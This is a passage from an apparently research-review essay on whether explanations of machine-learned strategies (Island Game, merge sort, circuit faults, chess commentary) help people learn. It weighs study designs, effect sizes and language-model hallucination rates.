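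The argument from inattention is weaker for people who want to learn. Gajos and Mamykina mention an earlier chess project in which people did learn from AI recommendations with explanations, and they note that chess players are usually thinking hard already. The same may be true of someone who has decided to master the cube. It was probably less true of the students in the ALLURE pilot, most of whom barely used the tutorial.

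### Where the views are compatible

These views overlap more than their labels suggest. Lieder's group has also turned machine strategies into flowcharts, and found that these improved decisions more than training with performance feedback did (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2020, *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*). Later work in the same line, *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022), favours step-by-step instructions over flowcharts. Shymanski and colleagues don't think all explanations are empty. They recommend "actionable" ones, which give learners new information they can use to choose a move.

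All three views could easily be true of the same learner. She can learn from a rule what to practise, she needs practice to use the rule quickly, and she gains nothing from an explanation she skips. How much each view applies probably also depends on the strategy. Explanations should help more with a rule about counting pairs than with sensing when a chess position is about to turn.

### Five points of dispute

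The views still make different predictions about what usually happens. The table lists results that would count against each one. E again stands for the explanatory effect.

| Question | Against the teaching view | Against the practice view | Against the reassurance view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do explanations beat practice with answers? | E stays near zero in large studies, even for short rules that are easy to apply | E is clearly positive when both groups get the same practice and answers | Informative explanations raise unaided scores above those from placebic explanations and from answers alone |
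| Does fluent text teach? | Readers of a short, accurate rule do no better than people who see only examples | People who only read solve new problems as well as people who practised | Beginners rate fluent but empty text well below text that teaches |
| Does format matter? | Demonstrations teach just as much without the rule as with it | A written rule teaches as well as practice with feedback in the same time | Learners who get the answer with the explanation later do as well as those who had to work it out |
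| Does confidence track skill? | Explanations usually raise confidence without raising scores | People who practise with feedback misjudge their skill as badly as people who only read | Satisfaction and confidence reliably predict unaided scores, even when some explanations are empty |
| Do gains last? | The advantage over self-learners fades within days, or when the puzzle looks different | Weeks later, people who read the rule do better than people who practised | Explained learners keep their advantage long after the tutor's help ends |

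A gap between confidence and skill would count against the teaching view without refuting it, because a person can learn a rule and still overestimate how well they have mastered it. An E near zero in large studies of simple rules would be much harder to reconcile with that view.

Supporters of each view can also explain away results that contradict it. If an explanation fails, a supporter of the teaching view can say that the rule was too complicated, which is fair only if the experimenters set the limits of the cognitive window before anyone saw the scores. If an explanation succeeds, a supporter of the practice view can call it feedback, and a supporter of the reassurance view can say that the successful learners were unusually engaged. Experimenters can rule out these last two replies by giving both groups identical feedback and assigning people at random, so that keen learners are equally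 likely to end up in either group.

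## When explaining a learned game strategy helps players and when it harms them

In the noughts-and-crosses experiment by Ai and colleagues, two groups of players got the same practice and saw the same answers, but only one group read explanations of rules that a program had learned. The explanations helped with the rule of middle difficulty and made no clear difference with the easiest. With the hardest rule, players did worse after reading them.

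### A disguised game and three rules

Ai and colleagues disguised noughts and crosses as a game called the Island Game. It has three islands with three territories each, and every territory has one or more resources, such as fish or water. A player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Three of the eight winning lines in noughts and crosses become islands, and the other five become resources. The lines are much harder to see in this form because territories that share a resource need not be next to each other.

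The rules came from MIPlain, an ILP program that learned to win noughts and crosses as the first player. It started out knowing what a legal move is, what a won game looks like and what a pair is. A pair means two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. From these concepts it worked out three rules:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, make a move that gives you exactly two pairs, too many to block at once, and leaves your opponent with none.
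- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, which your opponent has to block. This works only if you can then use the two-move rule.

Players can easily forget the last part of the three-move rule. Suppose that in ordinary noughts and crosses X has the top left corner, O has the bottom right corner and it is X's turn. X can make a pair by taking the top right corner. O blocks in the middle of the top row, X takes the bottom left corner, and X now has two pairs while O has none. If X instead makes a pair by taking the middle of the top row, O blocks in the top right corner and gets a pair down the right-hand side. X has to block that pair and no longer has a forced win. Both opening moves make a pair, so a player who remembers only "make one pair" can't tell which is better.

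In the experiment, players played a practice game against a computer that moved at random. They then took a first test of 15 boards, with one chance to pick the best move on each. Five boards offered a win in one move, five in two and five in three. During training, both groups learned what a pair is and answered nine practice questions, choosing between two highlighted moves and then seeing which was right. The explained group also saw pictures of how play would continue, with comments on the pairs each side would get. The comment on a wrong move could be just "Not enough pair(s)". The final test had no explanations and reused the boards from the first test, rotated and flipped.

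Both groups knew what a pair was, so the experiment measures the value of the rules and not of the concept. Learning to see pairs may be most of what people need, and the self-learners had that benefit too. The researchers also helped the program teach by giving it the concept of a pair and adjusting the wording of its rules by hand.

### Better on two-move wins, worse on three-move wins

Ai and colleagues had already run three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses. The participants were undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school, and workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. None showed a consistent effect. The researchers think the adults knew the game too well to improve much, and that the pupils had limited attention and got more information than they could take in. They designed the Island Game to deal with the first problem.

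The experiment with the new game had 90 online participants. The analysis included the 58 whose first-test scores were within one standard deviation of the average on every kind of board, 29 in each group. The two groups started at a similar level. On the final test, the group given explanations did better than the self-learners on two-move wins (p = 0.028) but no better on one-move wins. Its performance on three-move wins fell (p = 0.005).

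Assuming an ordinary two-sided test, a p-value of 0.028 in groups this size corresponds to a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, which would be a respectable benefit from nine practice questions. But the researchers tested three kinds of board, and each extra test raises the chance of a false positive. After a standard correction for this, the harm is still significant, but the benefit narrowly misses significance. The lack of a difference on one-move wins is weak evidence of no effect, since groups of 29 can reliably detect only effects of about 0.74 standard deviations or more.

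For three-move wins, the sentence that gives the p-value describes a fall in the explained group's own performance, whereas E compares that group with self-learners. The paper's abstract does say that the explained group did significantly worse than unaided learners, but a p-value that clearly belongs to that comparison would be useful.

Students at the University of Bamberg played the game too, but only 13 finished, and only nine of them had middling first scores: seven in the explained group and two in the self-learning group. Two self-learners are too few to establish anything about E, and the researchers found no clear effect. They still cite the student results alongside the online ones as evidence of harm.

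### How long a rule can people take in?

Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with the cognitive window. Its first limit is about the size of the rule. They picture a learner as someone searching through all the sets of rules that might be correct, and they count the possibilities with a formula from the theory of ILP:

$$B = m^n \times p^{(1+j)n}$$

Here n is the number of clauses (single if-then statements) in the rule set. Each clause follows one of m templates, has at most j conditions and draws on p concepts. For the Island Game, the researchers use m = 4, j = 2 and p = 2, with moving and counting pairs as the two concepts. To build a clause, a learner picks one of the four templates, then chooses one of the two concepts for the conclusion and for each of the two conditions. That makes 4 × 2³ = 32 possible clauses, so there are 32ⁿ candidate rule sets with n clauses. This gives 1,024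 rule sets with two clauses, 1,048,576 with four and about 34 billion with seven.

The two-move rule has two clauses. The three-move rule has seven, because it contains the two-move rule.

To find out how many clauses people can manage, Ai and colleagues asked some players to explain six of their moves in writing. The three-move rule has four conditions about pairs. Online players seldom mentioned more than one, and students seldom more than two. MIPlain's program uses two clauses to state the first condition and four to state the first two, so the researchers put the limit at two clauses for the online players and four for the students. The three-move rule is too long for either group, so their theory predicts that explaining it would harm players.

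These limits are lower than some earlier researchers assumed. Ai and colleagues mention an ILP program for chess endgames whose designers allowed about seven clauses per definition, based on the old estimate that people can hold seven items, plus or minus two, in short-term memory.

### How much work is it to apply a rule?

The second limit is about effort. Ai and colleagues estimate it by counting the symbols that a program has to handle while it applies a rule. A board costs 10 units, one for the board itself and one for each of its nine squares. Making a single move then costs 34 units:

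| Step | Units |
|---|---|
| Ask for a move from the current board: "move" (1), the board (10) and a blank for the new board (1) | 12 |
| Fill in the new board: "move" (1), the old board (10) and the new board (10) | 21 |
| Record that the move is legal | 1 |
| Total | 34 |

An explanation can help only if the rule takes less mental work to apply than a solution that uses as few concepts as possible. The researchers take that solution from MIGO, an earlier program that can make moves and recognize a won game but has no concept of a pair. MIGO's rule for a two-move win is roughly "find a move after which you can win whatever your opponent does". Someone using it has to imagine each reply and look for a win after it. With MIPlain's rule, they only have to imagine their own move and count the pairs.

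| | One-move win | Two-move win | Three-move win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Candidate rule sets | 32 | 1,024 | About 34 billion |
| Cheaper to apply than MIGO's rule? | No, the same | Yes | Yes |
| What the window implies | No benefit | A benefit is possible | Harm |
| Result for the online players | No clear difference | Better | Worse |

On this measure the three-move rule is cheaper than looking ahead, so its failure has to come from its length. (The discussion in the preprint by Ai and colleagues is confusing here because it twice prints the label of the two-move rule where it means the three-move rule. The published article has the right label.)

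The cost measure is crude, however, because it leaves out the work of counting pairs. It assigns 13 units to the check for two pairs on any board, even when the player has to find the lines by matching resources instead of seeing them on a grid. It therefore misses any extra effort that the disguise causes.

### Problems with the cognitive window

The researchers derived the size limits from the same experiment they used to test them, so the close fit between the window and the results in the table is less convincing than it looks. The 30 online players who wrote answers were separate from the 58 in the main analysis, though both groups came from the same pool of 90. Among the students, the two groups overlapped. A proper test would set the limits in one experiment and use them to predict the results of another. With only three rules, many other theories would also fit. For example, a teacher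 might explain the results without counting clauses, by saying that the first rule was too easy to need explaining and the third too hard to take in.

The formula also adds little to a count of clauses. The values of m, p and j are the same throughout, so the number of candidates depends only on the number of clauses. In this experiment, "at most a million candidates" means the same as "at most four clauses". To tell these two limits apart, researchers would need to test rules of the same length built from different numbers of concepts.

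The size of a search is also an odd measure of how difficult an explained rule is, because people who have just read the rule don't need to search for it. If anything, 34 billion candidates should be a bigger problem for the self-learners. Ai and colleagues answer that players who were given the explanation remembered only part of the rule, and the example with the two corners shows how that could hurt. Players who remember part of a rule may apply it confidently instead of looking ahead or following a hunch, as someone with no rule would.

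Players may also have mixed up the rules. In a two-move win the right move makes two pairs, and in a three-move win it makes exactly one. Players met both rules within nine practice questions, along with comments that a wrong move made too few pairs. If confusion caused the harm, the three-move rule might be harmless when taught alone. The experiment can't rule this out because every player who received explanations saw all three rules. Extra reading time or tiredness might also have contributed, since no group read uninformative explanations for comparison.

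None of the 86 written answers about three-move wins reached level 3 on the 0-to-4 scale, which requires stating all of the rule's parts clearly and in order. This is weak evidence of a limit on what people can understand, because players may have understood the rule without writing it down. They were online workers near the end of a long session, with little reason to write a full account of a three-step plan. The researchers also preferred to ask about moves that players had got wrong or hesitated over.

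Ai and colleagues also conclude that explanations improved what people wrote about two-move wins. Among the online players, 2 of 37 answers from the group given explanations were of high quality, compared with 1 of 33 from the self-learners, which is no evidence of an improvement. The difference was larger among the students, at 9 of 23 compared with 1 of 9, but the nine self-learner answers came from only four people.

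The choice of players and boards is less of a worry. Players were kept if they had middling scores on the first test, which came before the explanations, so the selection shouldn't favour either group, although the paper doesn't mention fixing the cut-off in advance. The selection excluded more than a third of the online players, so the results may not apply to very weak or very strong ones. Reusing the boards shouldn't favour either group, since both had seen them and neither had seen the answers, but it means the final test covered only near transfer within the same session.

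There is decent evidence that explaining a machine's strategy to people can make them play worse, and somewhat weaker evidence that a short rule helped them. The claim that harm begins beyond a particular number of clauses is still a hypothesis.

### Rules that are hard to find but easy to use

In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) were the first to claim that they had met Michie's standard. The paper came two years before the Island Game preprint and reported a much larger benefit. They asked 43 cognitive science students to work out when an invented chemical reaction would give off heat. The chemistry disguised the concept "grandparent", so one substance had to lead to another through two links in a row. Each link could be one of two kinds, which gave four combinations, and an ILP program called Metagol expressed these as four rules.

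The researchers randomly assigned 22 of the students to look for the rules themselves, using the same examples as the program. Thirteen wrote something down, and one got it right. The researchers left that student out of the analysis of scores. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a test of new cases. They then saw Metagol's rules and averaged 5.24 on a second test.

Practice could account for some of that gain, but a second group of 21 students, who did an unrelated task and then went straight to the rules, averaged 4.33. That is about 1.1 standard deviations above the first group's 1.76, and students were randomly assigned to the two groups. The first group's average leaves out the one self-learner who found the rules, but including that student's perfect score of 7 raises it only to 2.0.

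So the benefit was large, but it isn't clear that the students learned anything they could use without the rules in front of them. Muggleton and colleagues don't say whether they hid the rules during the second test, though their definition of comprehension requires it. In a related experiment in the same paper, they showed the program again next to the first question. If the rules stayed visible, the students were following instructions. The students were also unusually well prepared, because they had all studied Prolog, the programming language the rules were written in.

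The task was also unlike a game. Each question asked whether a relation held or which substances satisfied it, so nobody had to plan a series of moves or track an opponent. King still describes the study as the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning, and argues that programs for scientific research should aim for the same standard.

The related experiment tested whether an extra concept makes a rule easier to understand. In it, 78 students read short programs that defined family relations and answered seven questions about each. The definition of "great-grandparent" needs eight clauses if it mentions only mothers and fathers, but three if it can use the concept "parent". Shortening a rule this much should bring it inside the cognitive window, but the extra concept didn't help in general. The clearest sign of a benefit was about 1.6 more correct answers out of seven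 on "great-grandparent" (p = 0.09), and it appeared only when the relations had meaningless names and students didn't have to name the concept beforehand.

Students scored lowest on "ancestor", even though its definition needed only four clauses. The definition is recursive, meaning that it refers to itself, so a reader has to apply it repeatedly to move up the family tree. This suggests that a short rule can still be too much work to apply.

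Students who named a concept correctly also tended to understand it better. On "ancestor", those who gave a correct name averaged 5.75 out of 7, and those who gave a wrong one averaged 3.08. A good name may help people think, or people who already understand a program may find it easier to name. Asking students to name the program before answering the questions did not improve their answers, which makes the first explanation less likely.

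### Teaching the easier part first

After the Island Game, Ai and colleagues suggested that a tutor could teach a rule in pieces if it is too long to take in at once. They also suggested a way to correct individual mistakes. One player could have won immediately by completing an island but blocked the opponent on another island instead. From that move alone, a program learned a rule describing what the player seemed to be doing. A tutor could explain how such a rule differs from the correct one, though the researchers had not yet tried this with learners.

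*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* later tested the effect of lesson order. Participants arranged fruits by weight. They couldn't see the weights but could compare two fruits at a time on a balance. One lesson was about merging, which means combining two ordered rows into a single ordered row. The other was about sorting a jumbled row. Merging is useful for sorting because merge sort, the method the program had learned, repeatedly merges short ordered rows into longer ones.

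The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 whose scores on a short reasoning test were close to average. These 79 were in four groups of about 20, two of which learned merging first and two sorting first. In each pair, one group got explanations of merging, in text and pictures based on the program's rules, while the other saw only whether its answers were right. Nobody got explanations of sorting. At the end, everyone sorted eight rows of fruit and was scored on how closely their order matched the correct one.

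People who learned merging first did better at sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting, whichever people learned first. This comparison was between groups of 40 and 39 people, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.63 standard deviations or larger.

The researchers had expected this null result for merging. The program's rule for merging was already as simple as they thought a solution could be, so on their theory an explanation could not save players any effort. But the theory predicts only that E will not be positive, and they counted the lack of a significant benefit as confirmation, as they had for one-move wins in the Island Game. A small study can easily miss a real benefit and so appear to confirm this kind of prediction.

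The proposed explanation for the effect of order uses a calculation like the one for the Island Game. If merging is already known, the program needs three clauses to define sorting and has a vocabulary of eight terms, which gives roughly 8³ = 512 possibilities. Without merging, it needs five clauses and has six terms, which gives roughly 6⁵ = 7,776. Someone who already understands merging therefore has fewer possibilities to search through.

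A simpler explanation, however, is that people may recall recent material better, as the researchers acknowledge. All four groups took the sorting test last, so people who learned merging first had just practised sorting, while the others had worked on merging in between. A short, unrelated task before the final test would have made the groups more comparable.

The lesson for the three-move rule is also uncertain. If a player has fully mastered the two-move rule, its two clauses no longer count as new material. That leaves five new clauses, still over the limit of four that the researchers estimated for students.

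### Did explanations change how people sorted?

The most favourable evidence for explanations in the sorting study is in the methods people used. The researchers recorded which fruits each person compared and matched the sequence to 24 versions of standard sorting algorithms. They then looked for the method whose use had increased most in each group between practice and the final test.

| Group | Method that gained most | People using it in practice | People using it in the final test |
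|---|---|---|---|
| Merging first, with explanations | Quick sort | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Merging first, without explanations | Merge sort | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Sorting first, with explanations | Dictionary sort | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Sorting first, without explanations | Insertion sort | 7 of 19 | 18 of 19 |

Quick sort is an efficient method that picks one item and divides the rest into those lighter and those heavier than it. People in the first group gave better answers when they used something like it (an average of 0.83, against 0.73 for their other answers). The researchers conclude that when people learn merging first, explanations lead them to adopt efficient strategies that also work better for them.

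People with no programming background arrived at something like quick sort, which is interesting. But the comparison is between answers within one group, and people chose their own methods, so more careful participants may have sorted more accurately and also picked better methods. The last group, which had neither explanations nor the helpful order, shows a similar pattern. Nearly everyone in it used insertion sort at least once in the final test, and the answers that used it also scored higher than the rest (0.88 against 0.64). The group that learned merging first without explanations was the one that moved towards merge sort, the method the program had learned.

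Among people who learned merging first, the average score was roughly 0.75 with explanations and 0.83 without, as estimated from the published figures. Explanations had no significant effect in the study, so this gap may well be chance. But it doesn't support the idea that the explained group's new methods made it better at sorting overall.

### Later evidence

No direct replication of the Island Game seems to have appeared from 2024 to early December 2026. The closest later test of the same idea is the circuit-fault experiment in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025), which again points to the complexity of an explanation relative to the difficulty of the task as a factor.

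*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (August 2026) found a faint hint of harm in a cooperative video game. People who played alongside an AI partner without explanations did about half a standard deviation better than those who received them, but with only 38 people in the comparison, the difference was not significant (p = 0.136). The researchers suggest that the participants, most of whom were experienced gamers, may have found the best way to pass objects to their partner on their own, which would have made the explanations redundant. If so, the explanations failed for roughly the same reason as those for one-move wins in the Island Game, where players had little to gain from being told the rule.

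## Whether language-model explanations convey a strategy and teach it

People had to write templates for the explanations in the Island Game, and a new strategy would need new templates. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could avoid this work by explaining any strategy in plain English. But a fluent explanation may not convey the strategy, and people may not learn from it even if it does. Ai and colleagues tested both whether the explanations conveyed the strategy and whether people learned from them in their circuit-fault experiment. They posted the paper in September 2025 and revised it in January 2026.

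### Finding a broken gate in the fewest tests

In the experiment, power flows from batteries through numbered gates to a lightbulb. One gate is broken, so the bulb is off. The learner can supply extra power at one cable, which bypasses the gates before it. If the bulb comes on, the broken gate is one of those bypassed; otherwise, it is one of the others.

Suppose one of eight gates in a row is faulty. A test after gate 4 splits the possible faults 4–4, so four remain either way. A test after gate 1 splits them 1–7. One time in eight this finds the fault at once, but otherwise seven possibilities remain, so the average number remaining is 1/8 × 1 + 7/8 × 7 = 6.25. Someone who keeps halving the possibilities needs three tests, while working along the row one gate at a time may take seven.

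The information that a test provides, in bits, depends on p, the share of possible faults in the smaller group:

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

| Split of eight possible faults | Average number left | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4–4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3–5 | 4.25 | 0.95 |
| 2–6 | 5 | 0.81 |
| 1–7 | 6.25 | 0.54 |

Ai and colleagues scored each choice by how much information it provided, as a share of what the best available test would have provided. This is a sensible way to measure a test's value, but it is lenient as a measure of learning, because a participant who only roughly tries to halve the possibilities and gets a 3–5 split still receives 95% of the points.

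Branching circuits are harder. Suppose that gate 1 is on one branch, gates 2 to 5 are on another, and both branches feed gate 6, which needs power from both. Gates 7 and 8 come after it. The best test is at the end of the long branch, after gate 5. If the bulb comes on, the fault is in gates 2 to 5, and otherwise it is in gate 1, 6, 7 or 8. To work out that this test is best, a learner has to count the gates whose power can reach the bulb only through the tested cable, a step that the rule "test in the middle" doesn't include.

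### How LENS writes an explanation

The researchers' system, LENS, works in four steps:

1. An ILP program called Hopper learns five short logic programs, each from a single circuit and each building on the last. The final one picks the best test.
2. Two language models that specialize in computer code translate the logic programs into English.
3. A more general model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, combines the translations into one explanation and invents everyday names for the parts.
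4. Three language models grade the result from 1 to 10, considering qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail.

The model judges rated LENS explanations above those that a general model wrote without the translations, especially when the logic programs had meaningless names. They also rated them above the templates from the Island Game and the fruit-sorting study, which they marked down for lacking context and depth. This comparison put the templates at a disadvantage, because they were meant to accompany pictures. The judges' ratings may also be a poor guide to what helps people, because the templates are the explanations with some evidence of having done so.

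The judges missed serious errors too. One explanation advised following the path from the battery to the bulb and choosing the test with the most equal numbers of gates before and after it. This works for gates in a row, but in the branching example, a learner who followed the short branch would count only gates 1, 6, 7 and 8 and test after gate 6. That test splits the gates 6–2, not 2–2 as the learner would think, because gates 2 to 5 also come before it. The three judges gave this explanation 8, 6 and 9 out of 10.

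The researchers therefore checked the top-scoring quarter of explanations themselves before choosing one for each of three lessons. Even so, the one they chose for dividing the gates into two groups seems to be wrong. The learned program looks for gates that feed only the tested cable, but the text describes gates that get all their power from that cable, which reverses the direction of flow. Both versions produce the same groups when the gates are in a row. In the branching example, however, no gate gets all its power from the cable tested after gate 5, so following the text would put all eight gates in one group. Ai and colleagues considered this text a correct account of the strategy, and their participants read it.

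### The trial with 144 learners

The trial's three lessons covered finding gates that power only one bulb, dividing gates into two groups, and choosing a test. Everyone got visual feedback on their answers. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 got only this feedback, 62 also read LENS text, and 42 also read short text by an expert. Both groups of readers also saw extra highlighting in their feedback.

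Everyone then worked on 15 problems without explanations. Five were about circuits, five about finding a clog in a system of water pipes, and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The same principle applies to all of them, so the pipe and list problems tested whether people could apply it beyond circuits.

The groups did not differ reliably on circuits (p = 0.32), water flow (p = 0.85) or list search (p = 0.41). The researchers planned these tests in advance, which makes the result more trustworthy, but a comparison of 40 people with 62 can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.57 or more. A benefit half that size could easily have gone undetected, particularly with such lenient scoring.

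The expert's text didn't reliably help either, so we shouldn't attribute this result entirely to language models. Either a short rule added little to examples with feedback, or the trial was too small to show what the rule added. This is weak evidence against the teaching view.

Ai and colleagues then looked at the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. On circuits, those who read expert text outscored those who had learned alone by 1.08 standard deviations (p = 0.046) and those who read LENS text by 0.97 (p = 0.038). LENS readers did no better than people who had learned alone (p = 0.75). If this result holds up, only concise explanations teach capable learners a strategy.

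This result is much weaker evidence than the main one, however. The researchers looked for it after the planned tests had found nothing. If the 56 people were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the whole sample, only about 16 had expert text and 16 had learned alone. A significant result from groups that small will probably overstate the true effect. The first problem, which determined who counted as a good starter, also appears to have come after the lessons. If so, the explanations could have influenced who counted, and random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups were similar.

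The same search turned up inconsistent signs that expert text helped with transfer. On list search, the benefit appeared among people who started well and spent longer reading. On water flow, it appeared among people who started well and read quickly, and only on the harder problems. Chance can produce such patterns when researchers divide a sample repeatedly, even if someone can think of a reason for them afterwards.

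The trial is also limited by its language models, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which date from early 2025. Today's models might write shorter and more accurate explanations, but no one seems to have repeated the trial with them. Most of the newer studies are about chess, and they test whether explanations are accurate and usable more often than whether anyone learns from them.

### Can a player follow a strategy from text?

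A chess engine chooses its moves by searching a tree of possible moves. This tree is accurate but tedious to read. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) used a language model to turn such trees into short descriptions. For each puzzle, they first cut the tree down to the engine's best move for the solver, the opponent's three best replies, the solver's best answer to each reply, and so on.

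Even this reduced tree grows quickly. A player who has to make three moves may need answers for 13 positions (1 + 3 + 9), and one who has to make five may need 121. Chess positions typically allow about 35 moves, so a complete tree would be far larger.

Cui and colleagues scored each description by having a player read it and play the puzzle, then using the engine to convert the final position into a probability of winning. This is a much better test than having a model rate how helpful the text seems, because elegant but useless text doesn't improve the player's result.

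How well a strategy does in a test also depends on the opponent's replies. In noughts and crosses, a player might follow the rule "win if you can, block if you must, otherwise take the centre, then a corner, then a side". This draws against an opponent who starts in the centre. But an opponent who starts in a corner can take the opposite corner next. The player then takes a third corner under the rule, and the opponent blocks in the last corner, which creates two threats at once. A test against only the usual centre opening would miss this weakness. The researchers therefore tried three replies at each of the opponent's turns and continued with whichever one the player handled worst.

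Their main experiment used 100 puzzles, with two language models from OpenAI as the players. The table gives average probabilities of winning.

| What the player received | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| The position only | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Names of relevant concepts, such as "fork" | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Text that o3 wrote from the concept names | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Text that o3 wrote from the search tree | 0.81 | 0.58 |
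| The search tree itself | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| For comparison, the engine's own play | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Text based on the tree conveyed most of what the tree did, but lost some detail. Concept names alone didn't help o3 and helped the weaker player only modestly, which makes sense because "fork" doesn't specify which piece to move. The weaker player gained more when o3 wrote a description from the concept names, but largely because o3 added moves of its own. This is risky because the added moves can be illegal. In one puzzle, both models were given the concept names and recommended captures with the queen, when the only legal capture was with the king.

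Asking a model to criticize and rewrite its description had mixed results. This raised o3's score from 0.81 to 0.85 when o3 used its own text, but lowered it from 0.80 to 0.68 when o3 used text that gpt-oss-120b had written and rewritten. In one rewrite, gpt-oss-120b still gave the right first move but then called the game lost, although it had called the position favourable in its shorter first version.

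### People following the same kind of text

The researchers also gave 30 university students 30 puzzles from *Chess Tactics for Kids*. Each student solved ten puzzles without text, ten with the book's solution and ten with a description by o3. The puzzles rotated between these conditions, so an easy set couldn't favour any one condition.

| What the students received | Expected reply only | Hardest of three replies |
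|---|---|---|
| The position only | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| The book's solution | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Text by o3 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| For comparison, the best possible score | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Both o3's text and the book's solutions helped students. Against the expected reply, o3's text brought students more than halfway from their unaided score to the best possible one. Against the hardest of three replies, o3's text brought them about a quarter of the way, and the book's solutions brought them about a third. It is unclear which text helped more, because the two differ by 0.02 and 0.03, the spread between students is about 0.12, and the researchers report no significance tests.

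This experiment measured how well students could follow instructions. The text stayed on screen while they made their moves, and they never played a similar puzzle without it. Of the four outcomes, this is closest to copying the program's moves. The experiment does show that a language model can put enough of a short strategy into words for people to use it, which LENS left uncertain.

As a player, o3 scored higher with its own text than with the book's, whether it faced one reply or three, which is a reason not to use models in place of human readers. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a much larger gap between a model and people on an ordinary task, telling AI-written text from human writing. With the same explanations, a language model acting as a participant was right 76.4% of the time, while people were close to chance. The researchers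 suspect that the model already knew how to recognize such text, so it didn't depend on the explanation. When they used data on people's decisions to train a model to write explanations, people correctly identified 60.8% of the AI-written texts, over 12 percentage points more than with any other explanations the researchers tried.

An explanation can fail to help a learner because it is false, because it is true but isn't the reason for the machine's choice, or because it gives the right reason but is too long to use. A single quality rating doesn't distinguish these failures, although they have different remedies.

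### False statements

In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models' chess commentary is false. They asked models to explain 325 moves to a club-level player, split each commentary into small claims, and had GPT-5.4 check the claims with chess software. For 125 of the moves, they also measured how many of the ideas in an expert's commentary the model mentioned. Some models could use chess tools while writing to look up the position of the pieces, the legal moves and the engine's analysis.

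| Model | False claims, without tools | False claims, with tools | Expert ideas covered, without tools | Expert ideas covered, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 9% | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 13% | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 7% | 58% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37% | 15% | 30% | 53% |

Tools reduced false claims for every model, but their effect on coverage was less consistent. Gemini's coverage fell because it ran out of tool calls on 25 of the 125 positions and wrote nothing for them. On the other 100, it covered about 60% of the expert's ideas.

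Without tools, models were also poor at noticing bad moves. Of 41 clear mistakes in the set, GPT-5.4 criticized five without tools and all 41 with them. This would be a serious fault in a tutor, since a learner who asked about a blunder would usually get a fluent explanation that didn't say the move was bad. The fix is fairly simple, though, because the engine already identifies bad moves.

An earlier scoring system based on a language model did not help identify false commentary. It gave high relevance scores to 96.9% of the commentaries GPT-5.4 wrote without tools, and to the same percentage of those in which at least half the claims were false.

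The tool-assisted checker of Hebbar and colleagues is better but imperfect. Each of four strong amateur players agreed with it at least 83% of the time when it marked a claim false, but only 14% to 57% of the time when it marked a claim true. The sample included only 15 such claims, but the real error rates may well be higher than those in the table.

Errors also differ in how much they matter to a learner. In the chess study with students, one description mentioned capturing a pawn when the piece was a knight. A participant noticed the mistake, which might have confused others, but the recommended move was still right. The error about counting gates along a single path would lead learners to choose worse tests in new circuits. Both errors count equally in a percentage of false claims.

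### True statements that miss the reason

Hebbar and colleagues give an example of a chess explanation that fails even though every claim in it is defensible. Black's queen gives check, forcing White's king to move. Black's rook then captures a bishop with check, which also opens a diagonal along which Black's queen can take White's queen. One model's commentary correctly praised the queen move, described the pressure on the king and mentioned possible checkmates, but it left out the rook move, so a reader would not learn why the queen move wins.

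Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tested whether the reasons that newer models give also apply to other positions. They showed each model four positions that could follow from a good move and four that could follow from a weaker one. The model had to propose features, written as small computer programs, that separated the two groups. The researchers tested each feature on 24 new positions. Eight came from the good move, eight from the weaker one, and eight from the good move and a later mistake that lost the advantage. The score was the lowest accuracy across these three groups.

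Claude Fable 5, one of the newest models in the study, averaged only 3.1%. One feature it gave was that White's and Black's queens were on two particular squares. This was true in the examples of the good move, but it was also true after the later mistake, so it couldn't be what made the position good.

A program that answered at random would average about 35%, because it would get some positions right in each group. A fixed detail that is present in all the positions with a later mistake scores zero. A score of 3.1% therefore means that the model almost always picked details that the later mistake left unchanged, not that 3.1% of its reasons were correct.

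To get better features, the researchers had models propose general ones, tested these on 200,000 positions, and kept those that were more common when the player to move was winning. They then selected the features that best fitted each new case. Fable 5 averaged 29.6% with this method, which they call BinProp. Fifteen titled players chose BinProp's explanations over the other kind 59.9% of the time, but the 95% interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no real preference.

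Press and Golubev measure whether an idea separates good positions from bad ones. An idea can do this without playing any part in the engine's calculation, and they don't claim that these features are the engine's reasons. Cui and colleagues use "faithful" in a similarly limited sense, to mean that a player can use a description to recover the engine's moves. The language model is given the moves in the search tree but not how the engine evaluates positions, so when it writes that a capture removes the main attacker, that purpose is the model's addition. This matters to someone who wants to understand the machine's knowledge, though, as with ALLURE's subgoals, it may not matter for teaching.

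### Do models explain their own choices faithfully?

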